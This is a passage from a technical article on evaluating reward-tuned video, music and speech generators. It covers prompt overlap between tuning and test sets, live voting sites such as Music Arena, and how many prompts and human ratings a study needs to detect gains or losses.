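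A random tenth of this pool is a weak test. The pool has about 27 sentences per song, so if the researchers split it by sentence, nearly every held-out sentence described a song that also appeared in the tuning set. Users of the web page could pick a suggested prompt instead of writing one, so identical prompts may also have ended up in both sets unless the researchers removed duplicates.

The paper does not explain why its figure of 10,028 captions exceeds the 5,521 in the public MusicCaps set. MusicCaps would be a poor held-out test for MusicRL because the tuning probably included most of the public captions, split into single sentences.

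DenseDPO's test prompts came from different sources than its tuning data but covered similar subjects. GPT-4o helped choose about 55,000 tuning videos by checking whether their captions described meaningful movement. It also picked the 419 MotionBench prompts, which describe people in motion, from existing sets such as MovieGenBench. These prompts are well suited to testing whether tuning preserves motion, but they can't show whether it adds motion to scenes that should be still, such as a mountain lake.

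Shin and colleagues do not say where their 1.6 million tuning texts came from, so readers can't tell how much the 50 test utterances differ from them. The test utterances resemble the call-centre speech used in the base model's final training, and this similarity probably favours both the base and tuned models over the three commercial services in the same test.

Other studies use their own test sets. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes checking video ranking models on internal sets of human preferences, and *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes human comparisons of videos on custom test sets. Keeping prompts private prevents other developers from tuning on them, but it also prevents readers from checking them for overlap with tuning prompts. Cideron and colleagues made that check possible by printing all 101 of their test prompts.

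### When the test's measures choose the training videos

In the VideoDPO study, the generator made four videos for each tuning prompt, and a score called OmniScore ranked them. The best and worst became a pair for DPO. OmniScore covers the same seven qualities as the half of VBench that rates a video on its own, plus how well the video matches the text, so the generators could learn what VBench rewards without seeing any of its prompts. Liu and colleagues then tested the tuned generators on VBench.

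| Generator, before and after tuning | VBench video quality | VBench match to the prompt | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 82.20 → 83.07 | 73.42 → 77.38 | 20.65 → 20.65 |
| T2V-Turbo | 82.71 → 83.80 | 73.93 → 73.81 | 21.15 → 21.18 |
| CogVideo | 82.35 → 83.00 | 67.10 → 66.99 | 19.81 → 19.79 |

Video quality rose for all three generators. For T2V-Turbo and CogVideo, however, the videos matched their prompts slightly less well, and PickScore, which wasn't used to choose the pairs, hardly changed. These two generators therefore made clear gains only in the qualities that OmniScore and VBench both measure. PickScore rates still images and can't detect better motion, so only people comparing the videos could settle whether they improved.

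The evidence for VideoCrafter2 is stronger. VideoCrafter2's success rate at showing the requested scene rose from 55% to 71%, and VBench checks scenes with a captioning model that apparently has no role in OmniScore. But its dynamic degree fell from 42.5% to 32.6%, even as its overall VBench score rose by 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also used overall VBench scores to compare several training settings, and each setting they adopted had the highest score or tied for it. Giving more weight to unusual pairs, for example, raised the score from 80.89 to 81.93. Some of that gain may be luck, because picking the best of several results tends to favor lucky ones. *Diffusion-APO* notes that the VBench scores of strong models fall within a narrow range, so even small effects of this kind can change a ranking.

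A model tuned on a measure does not always score highest on it. In one DenseDPO experiment, Wu and colleagues used VisionReward both to label the tuning pairs and to score the tuned model. Visual quality rose from 0.192 to 0.347, but the model tuned with human labels for each second of video reached 0.376. The overlap matters more when comparing automatic labellers. With the same tuning method, GPT o3's labels led to a score of only 0.284. VisionReward's labels may be better, since it matches human judgements of whole videos more often than GPT o3 does, but VisionReward was also used to score both models.

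The Korean speech study used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe the recordings for the base model's final training, to compute a likelihood score that formed part of the reward, and to calculate the character error rate in the test. If tuning taught the model a mispronunciation that Whisper recognises more easily, the error rate would fall and the mistake would look like an improvement. Calculating the error rate with a different recogniser would be an easy way to guard against this.

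An experiment in *TuneJury* shows why a separate measure is useful. The researchers adjusted the starting noise of two music generators to raise the score from their reward model, and the score rose for both. Separate measures of text match and similarity to reference music improved for TangoFlux but got worse for a small version of Stable Audio Open.

### When the test's human ratings train the reward

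Human ratings collected to validate a prompt suite are also useful as training data. Huang and colleagues suggest using the VBench ratings to tune generators or evaluation models, and they trained a vision-language model on those ratings to judge videos. Zheng and colleagues make the same suggestion for VBench-2.0. For *VideoGen-Eval*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 20 annotators judge more than 5,500 videos, and they suggest that the written feedback could support later training.

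If a developer trains a reward model on the VBench ratings and uses it to tune a generator on unrelated prompts, the tuned generator may still look better on VBench than on other prompts, because the reward model was trained on VBench's prompts. The reward model could also learn the annotators' narrow instructions, such as judging a subject's appearance without regard to the prompt.

Votes from a public website have already helped tune a music generator. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) presents a site where visitors compare two pieces of generated music. *TuneJury* trains a reward model partly on these votes, then uses it to pick a generator's best outputs for further training. If that generator joined Music Arena, it would be tested with the same kinds of prompts and voters that had shaped its reward.

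The researchers did protect the test of the reward model itself. They removed every comparison that also appears in the 1,340-pair Music Arena test set of *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for music reward models. This left 74 of the 205 comparisons in their own Music Arena test, and only 20 of those had a winner. When they retrained the reward model without any Music Arena votes, its accuracy on those 20 fell from 80% to 75%, a difference of one comparison.

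*MuseCritic* (2026) also uses Music Arena votes to test reward models, including TuneJury. As developers train more reward models on votes from the site, testers will need to know which votes were used to train each model. Removing comparisons that appear in both the training and test data helps, but the remaining ones still come from the same site and many of the same generators.

### When a language model rewrites the prompts

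Many video generators were trained on long, detailed captions, so developers often have a language model expand a user's short prompt before generation. *VisionReward* (2024) tuned CogVideoX-2B on about 9,400 preference pairs. All its experiments with that generator, including the VBench test, used the expansion method recommended for it.

Rewriting user prompts with a language model can undo much of the benefit of drawing them from a new source. A user's "gymnast backflip lol" looks nothing like a tuning caption, but the model may turn it into a paragraph about the gymnast, the camera angle and the lighting of the gym. If the tuning captions have the same form, the test measures how well the generator handles a new subject in a familiar style. To check for overlap, the developer needs to compare both the original and rewritten prompts with the tuning captions.

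Rewriting prompts can also hide overlap between two suites. Yang and colleagues built their 700 prompts partly from VBench, MovieGenBench and T2V-CompBench. They used GPT-4o to expand the prompts where necessary so that each describes the camera movement, background, subject, style and lighting. The prompts average 57 words, compared with fewer than 8 for VBench prompts. A developer who tuned on VBench prompts might find no matching sentence in this suite but still test on some of the same scenes.

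MotionBench also takes prompts from MovieGenBench, so good results on MotionBench and VideoGen-Eval may not be independent. Searching for matching text would miss much of this overlap. Suites should record where each prompt came from and keep the original wording.

### How a live site gathers prompts and votes

Live comparison sites let people use generators for free in exchange for votes. On Music Arena, visitors type any request into a text box. GPT-4o rejects requests that refer to copyrighted music or contain unsuitable material, then checks whether the remaining requests call for vocals or a particular length. The site sends each request to two generators that can handle it and delivers both pieces together, so the faster generator gains no advantage.

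Visitors must listen to at least four seconds of each piece before they can choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The site names the generators only after they answer. Visitors who choose a winner can download it, which encourages them to decide.

Some generators on the site need written lyrics, which GPT-4o supplies. A base model and its tuned version would need the same lyrics for a comparison, since listeners might otherwise choose the song with the better words.

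Live prompts have the great advantage of being new. A prompt that a visitor writes after tuning has ended can be in the tuning set only by coincidence. The mix of genres also reflects what visitors want to hear, whereas Cideron and colleagues aimed for a balance of genres. But Kim and colleagues plan to publish the data every month, so developers could use one month's prompts for tuning the next. A fair test would use only votes on prompts that visitors wrote after the developer had finished tuning.

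When the site opened in 2025, it did not have enough votes for a leaderboard. *TuneJury* uses 699 comparisons from July 2025 to January 2026, separate from the 1,340 in the CMI-RewardBench test set. Together, these suggest the site had collected at least 2,000 usable votes by early 2026. The 699 comparisons involve 14 music systems, which form 91 possible pairs. If 2,000 votes were spread evenly across those pairs, each would have about 22.

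Kim and colleagues mention similar sites for speech, images and video. Some speech studies have adopted parts of the approach. Shin and colleagues used the same kind of blind voting, but with 50 fixed utterances. Annotators in Inworld's listening test typed their own text, so the prompts were new, but not necessarily ones that people would use for their own purposes.

### What live votes can miss

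A leaderboard rank can't show what tuning changed unless the base model is on the site too. Even then, visitors may not write the prompts that would reveal a fault. For example, if one request in 50 asks for music without drums, there is a 64% chance that none of 22 votes will involve one.

The four-second minimum is also too short to reveal many faults. A visitor can vote before the chorus, without hearing whether the song ends properly. Music Arena records when people play and pause each piece, so a developer could separately analyse the votes of people who heard both pieces to the end.

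Each vote also combines several qualities. *CMI-RewardBench* reports a regression in which Music Arena votes were much more strongly related to automatic scores for musicality than to automatic scores for fit to the prompt. If the fit scores are less accurate, the regression would underestimate how much people care about fit, but Cideron and colleagues also found almost no link between users' choices and a different measure of fit. A tuned model could therefore rise on the leaderboard even if it ignores prompt details, such as a request for solo harmonica.

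The mix of visitors and requests is also limited. Kim and colleagues expect their visitors to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts. The site rejects requests that refer to copyrighted artists, though people make such requests of commercial generators.

### Users and raters

The people who judge a tuned model may also differ from those whose choices trained its reward. For MusicRL, members of the public supplied the 300,000 choices, while selected raters with long listening experience and fluent written English judged the results. Cideron and colleagues call this a population gap and list it as a limitation.

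They also say that users were curious about the music, whereas raters were following instructions and judging music made for other people's prompts. A user who wants a song for a morning run may not mind a missing trumpet, but a rater who sees the caption on the screen probably will.

Raters clearly preferred the model tuned on user choices to the base model, so the reward captured something that experienced listeners also value. The test can't show whether users would prefer the tuned model as strongly as the raters did. The users had also judged music from a different version of MusicLM than the one the researchers tuned, so they may have been reacting to different faults.

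Cideron and colleagues suggest measuring the improvement from the users' perspective. A developer could let users hear both the base and tuned models' music for their own new prompts. Raters could then answer specific questions about the music generated from prompts designed to expose faults. The two results should stay separate, because users may enjoy the tuned music more even if raters find that it no longer follows the caption.

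## How many prompts and ratings a human study needs

A result for one group of prompts uses only part of a study's ratings. If a tuned model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, its lead could easily be luck, but the same win rate over 5,000 comparisons is unlikely to be luck. Most studies fall between these sizes and collect several ratings for each prompt, so the total number of ratings makes them look more precise than they are.

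### The precision of a win rate

If three people compare the same two gymnast videos and one prefers the video with the backflip, the other two are more likely to prefer it too, because they are watching the same clips. Their three ratings therefore give less information about the models than single ratings of three different prompts would. The correlation $r$ measures how closely people's choices on the same pair are related. It is 0 if one person's choice doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if people always agree.

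Take a study with $P$ prompts and $k$ ratings per prompt, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the true win rate is $p$, a single rating has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of the $k$ ratings for one prompt has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big],$$

where the term with $r$ comes from the overlap between each rating and the other $k-1$. Averaging over $P$ independently chosen prompts divides this by $P$. The win rate is then as precise as if the study had collected

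$$N=\frac{Pk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ratings. The 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ either way.

Suppose $r$ is 0.3. A study the size of MusicRL's, with 101 prompts and three ratings each, has 303 ratings but an effective number of about 189. At a true win rate of 50%, the margin is about 7 points either way. For a category of 10 prompts, the effective number is about 19 and the margin is about 23 points.

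Cideron and colleagues reported an 83% win rate for MusicRL-R. About 236 ratings remained after they excluded ties, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, so by this reckoning the win rate is well above 50%.

Extra raters cannot make up for a short list of prompts, because $N$ stays below $P/r$ however large $k$ becomes. With 10 prompts and $r=0.3$, the limit is 33 effective ratings, so the margin never falls below 17 points. With the 50 utterances of KoCC-TTS and the same $r$, the margin never falls below about 7.6 points.

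### How much raters agree

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but studies of agreement suggest a plausible range. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had people compare videos from five models and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among crowd workers, alpha was 0.45 for video quality, 0.30 for overall preference and 0.25 for motion quality. Alpha is only a rough guide to $r$ for a base model and its tuned version. One of the five models, Gen-2, was clearly ahead, which makes agreement easier.

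Differences between prompts also create correlation. In the earlier example of the lake and the gymnast, the tuned model won 70% of comparisons on one kind of prompt and 20% on the other. With fifty prompts of each kind, that difference alone makes $r$ about 0.25.

Agreement about music depends heavily on the question. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026), people matched clips by separate musical attributes. Fleiss' kappa, which has the same endpoints as alpha, was about 0.60 for melody and lower for harmony and timbre. On one set of AI-generated clips, it was at most 0.19 for any attribute. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners in three countries judged how salty, sweet, bitter or sour generated music sounded, and alpha was between 0.10 and 0.19. People would probably agree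 more about whether a clip contains a violin.

Low agreement raises the effective number of ratings, but it often means people are guessing, which makes real differences look smaller. If half the listeners answer at random, a true preference of 70% shows up as 60%, and detecting it takes about four times as many ratings. Clear instructions help. After Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave their laboratory's raters definitions and examples, agreement about motion quality rose from 0.16 to 0.32.

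### More prompts or more raters

The table shows four ways to spend 300 ratings, again with $r=0.3$ and a true win rate of 50%.

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Effective ratings | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 6 points |
| 100 | 3 | 188 | 7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 81 | 11 points |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | 18 points |

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation, using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate repeated studies. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Rankings were also much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a given text, which pairwise comparison ensures.

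Other work favours more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a result more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. The recommendations differ partly because the studies measure different things. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes this line of research, in which a model does well if its answers resemble those of a pool of people. Several of the scores depend on how people's opinions are distributed on each item, which takes many people to measure. A win rate is an average over prompts, so adding prompts is usually a better use of the budget.

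Pandita and colleagues also identify a problem that the formula for $N$ leaves out: most raters judge many items and bring the same tastes to all of them. In one set of online comments, each batch of 20 had its own group of raters. When the simulation kept those groups together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

A developer can add this effect to the formula. Let $s$ be the correlation between one person's ratings of different prompts, and $R$ the number of raters, each with an equal share of the work. Then

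$$\frac{1}{N}=\frac{r}{P}+\frac{s}{R}+\frac{1-r-s}{Pk}.$$

Even a small $s$ matters when few people do the rating. With 101 prompts, three ratings each and $s=0.05$, the margin is about 14 points if the same three people rate everything and about 8 points if 30 people split the ratings.

Developers can also estimate the uncertainty without assuming either correlation. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), a music study with 80 listeners and ten ratings per excerpt, resamples both its listeners and its musical works 10,000 times and records how much the result varies. A standard test that treats every rating as independent would understate the uncertainty, a mistake that *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, also warns about.

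### How an overall gain can hide a loss

Suppose a tuned model wins 60% of comparisons on 91 prompts and 40% on another 10 that require fast movement. It wins 58% overall with a margin of error of 7 points, so the developer can fairly report an improvement. For fast movement, the margin is 22 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 18% to 62%. Reporting the category separately isn't enough if it contains only 10 prompts.

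Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. To have a 90% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by $\delta$, a study needs about

$$N=\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

independent ratings, leaving out ties. The table converts this into prompts with three ratings each, using $r=0.3$.

| True win rate | Independent ratings needed | Prompts with three ratings each |
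|---|---|---|
| 44% or 56% | 731 | 390 |
| 40% or 60% | 263 | 140 |
| 20% or 80% | 29 | 16 |

Small differences are common, and they take many prompts and ratings to detect. In the Pick-a-Pic data, Lee found that 14% of comparisons between image models had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%.

A severe loss on well-chosen prompts takes far fewer prompts to detect. If the tuned model wins only 20% of comparisons on prompts like the gymnast one, 16 such prompts are enough. Lee shows that when the difference between two models is spread evenly across kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the ratings does much better than keeping the original mix. When the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, as damage from reward tuning often is, a short screening round followed by more ratings of those kinds can help.

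### The time it takes to rate

Clip length limits the size of a test more in music than in video. If three raters compare two clips for each of 100 prompts, they play 600 clips in total. Playing each clip once takes 50 minutes for 5-second videos, 5 hours for 30-second pieces of music and 30 hours for three-minute songs, not counting time to answer. Raters could watch two videos side by side, which would halve the 50 minutes, but they have to listen to songs one at a time.

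Listeners also get tired. *AudioCALM* (2026), a paper on an audio generator, limits each session to 30 minutes. Under that limit, the 30-second clips would fill at least ten sessions. Using eight-second clips, as *Beyond File-Level Splits* does, would cut the five hours to 80 minutes. Eight seconds is long enough to judge sound quality, but not how a piece develops.

Developers who cannot use long clips for every prompt can reserve them for the few prompts that need them, such as captions that describe a change or songs that should come to an end.

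### Several samples per prompt

A generator produces something different each time it runs, and tuning may damage only some of its outputs. Suppose a tuned video model freezes in one of every five videos on the 10 prompts that require a jump, and never on other prompts. With one video per prompt, the developer would expect to see two videos that freeze and would have an 11% chance of seeing none. With five videos per prompt, the expected number is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 70,000.

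Outputs from the same model and prompt can vary considerably. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 12 language models each answered 10 creative prompts 100 times, and between 10% and 34% of the variance came from repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. The paper warns that with a single sample, chance variation can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt or the model. This also applies to video, music and speech, though the percentages may be different.

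A developer can test more samples without adding rating time by showing each of three raters a different pair of clips for the same prompt, instead of showing all three the same pair. This triples the number of outputs tested and probably lowers $r$, since the raters no longer share the same clips. But when two raters disagree, the developer cannot tell whether the cause is their tastes or the clips they saw.

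### The base model and several checkpoints

A study has to include the base model and the tuned model in the same test, because ratings from an earlier test are not a reliable baseline. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for reviewers, warns against comparing mean opinion scores (MOS) across papers or separate listening tests.

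Listeners try to use the whole rating scale, whatever range of quality they hear, so the same recording can earn a 3 among excellent recordings and a 4 among poor ones. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied this with a series of tests that narrowed step by step to the better systems. If a developer added a badly overoptimised version to a mean opinion score (MOS) test, the scores of the base model and a good tuned version might both rise and end up closer together. Pairwise comparisons are less prone to this bias.

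Testing several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during tuning, shows where quality peaks and which aspect of it declines first. To save time, the developer can compare each checkpoint only with the base model. Three checkpoints then need three comparisons per prompt, instead of the six needed to compare every pair among all four models, as VBench does.

Picking the best checkpoint and reporting its score from the same test exaggerates the gain. If five checkpoints were all as good as the base model, and each score had an independent margin of error of 7 points, the highest-scoring one would win about 54% of its comparisons on average. The developer should pick a checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

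Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. The *evalci* software includes Holm's correction, which sorts $m$ results from the smallest p-value to the largest. The smallest must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first result that misses its threshold. Cooper and colleagues caution that such corrections can hide real differences, so it helps to name a few main comparisons before the test.

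### Separate questions for motion and prosody

If raters give only an overall preference, a video with a sharper picture can win even if it leaves out the backflip in the prompt. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ask separately about video quality, temporal quality, motion quality, fit to the prompt, ethics and overall preference. Their definition of motion quality covers smoothness and physical plausibility as well as whether there is enough movement, so a calm, smooth video could still win. Asking which video better shows the action in the prompt avoids this.

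Speech has a similar problem, because the usual five-point scale comes from Recommendation P.800 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which covers transmission quality. A listener can reasonably rate a recording as excellent because it is free of noise, even if the voice is flat. *AudioCALM* uses a version of this scale from a later recommendation, P.808. It has listeners rate music separately for quality and fit to the caption, but speech only for quality, since a program can check the words. This saves time, but after reward tuning the developer may not know whether a higher speech rating means better delivery or just cleaner sound.

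Asking whether speech is "natural" isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues consider the term underspecified and say basic MOS tests of naturalness have become saturated, so many good systems get similar ratings. The scales in *UniVocal* (2026), a paper on generating speech and singing, are more specific. The lowest rating for emotion describes delivery that is "flat, monotonous, or emotionally neutral". The prosody scale suits reward-tuned speech less well. Its lowest rating describes delivery that is both unclear and monotonous, and its highest requires crisp words as well as natural intonation, so a monotone voice with perfect diction fits neither.

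Some listeners cannot answer specific questions about music. In *Beyond File-Level Splits*, listeners rated melody, rhythm, harmony and overall musicality, and could say they were unable to judge instead of guessing. They chose this option for about 13% of the harmony ratings, 5% of the melody ratings and almost none of the rhythm ratings.

Different people should answer the specific question and the question about overall appeal, because someone who has just counted the turns in a backflip will probably pay more attention to motion when choosing a favourite. For sound, the developer should also match the loudness of the clips, because volume affects ratings and tuning may have changed it.

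Papers often leave out basic details of their human studies. Zhang, Ma and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found that 44 relied entirely on automatic scores. Many of the other 45 did not report how many people took part or how they were recruited. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to state the number of listeners, samples and ratings, the exact question, the scale and the statistical test.

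### A test for "no worse than the base model"

Developers often want to show that tuning has left motion or prosody intact. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test will almost never find one. With 10 prompts, a 50% win rate on motion could reflect a true rate as low as 27%. Lee recommends calling such results underpowered.

A better method is to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose the developer will accept a win rate on motion of 40% or more, which is 10 points below even. The tuned model passes if the whole 95% interval lies above 40%. In general, with an acceptable loss of $m$, an observed win rate $\hat p$ and ties counted as half a win, the condition is

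$$\hat p-1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}>0.5-m.$$

If the two models are equally good, a study needs about $2.63/m^2$ effective ratings for a 90% chance of passing. This is Lee's formula with the acceptable loss, $m$, in place of the difference to detect. For an acceptable loss of 10 points and $r=0.3$, the study needs 140 prompts with three ratings each. Halving the acceptable loss to 5 points would take four times as many prompts.

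With 140 prompts, the margin is about 6 points.

| Observed win rate on motion | 95% interval | Significantly below 50%? | No worse by more than 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 42% to 54% | no | yes |
| 45% | 39% to 51% | no | not shown |
| 43% | 37% to 49% | yes | not shown |

In the second row, an ordinary test would find no significant loss, although a loss of more than 10 points remains possible.

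Developers judge how much loss is acceptable for their product, and a win rate is an awkward way to express that limit. A 40% win rate could mean that most videos move slightly less or that a few do not move at all. For prompts with a clear answer, the developer can limit the failure rate instead. For example, the developer might require that the share of questions listeners recognise in the tuned model's speech be no more than 5 percentage points below the base model's.

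Passing also means little if the prompts could not have exposed a loss. Cooper and colleagues advise caution in claiming that two systems are equivalent, and note that difficult test material can reveal more differences.

### An illustrative design

This example assumes a video model tuned on a reward for sharp, steady frames, which is likely to reduce motion, and again uses $r=0.3$. Before the main test, the developer compares an early, a middle and a late checkpoint with the base model on 80 separate prompts, with one rating per comparison. The 240 ratings take 40 minutes of viewing, and each checkpoint's win rate has a margin of 11 points. That is enough to notice a steep decline and pick a checkpoint, but not to measure its quality precisely.

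The main test has three blocks, none of whose prompts played a part in tuning the generator or training the reward model.

| Block | Prompts | Ratings | Question | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 from the same source as the tuning prompts | 300 | Which video do you prefer? | 7 points |
| Unseen source | 100 that users typed into a public service after tuning ended | 300 | Which video do you prefer? | 7 points |
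| Expected losses | 140 that require movement and that the base model usually handles | 420 | Which video do you prefer? | 6 points |
| Expected losses | the same 140, shown to other raters | 420 | Which video better shows the action described? | 6 points |

Each model generates three 5-second videos per prompt, so the three raters who answer a question each see a different pair. The 1,440 ratings take four hours of viewing in total and require 72 people if each person judges 20 pairs. *Beyond File-Level Splits* excluded 17 of its 97 recruits for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. To have 72 people left after a similar rate of exclusions, the developer should recruit about 88.

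Only 21 of the 72 people answer the question about the action. If their personal tastes add a correlation of 0.05, the chance that an undamaged model passes the 10-point test falls from 90% to about 73%. Having more people judge fewer pairs each would recover much of that loss.

A speech developer could keep the same numbers and fill the last block with sentences that expose flat speech. With 30-second music clips, the same design would take 24 hours of listening, so the developer would probably have to drop a block or accept wider margins of error.

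Suppose the tuned video model wins 62% on ordinary prompts, 60% on prompts from the unseen source and 55% on prompts that require movement, but only 38% when people judge the action. People still prefer its videos on prompts from the unseen source. The interval for the action question runs from 32% to 44%, so the model fails the 10-point test and has clearly lost some of the movement that its prompts describe. Pooling the three overall results would give a win rate of 59% and hide this loss.
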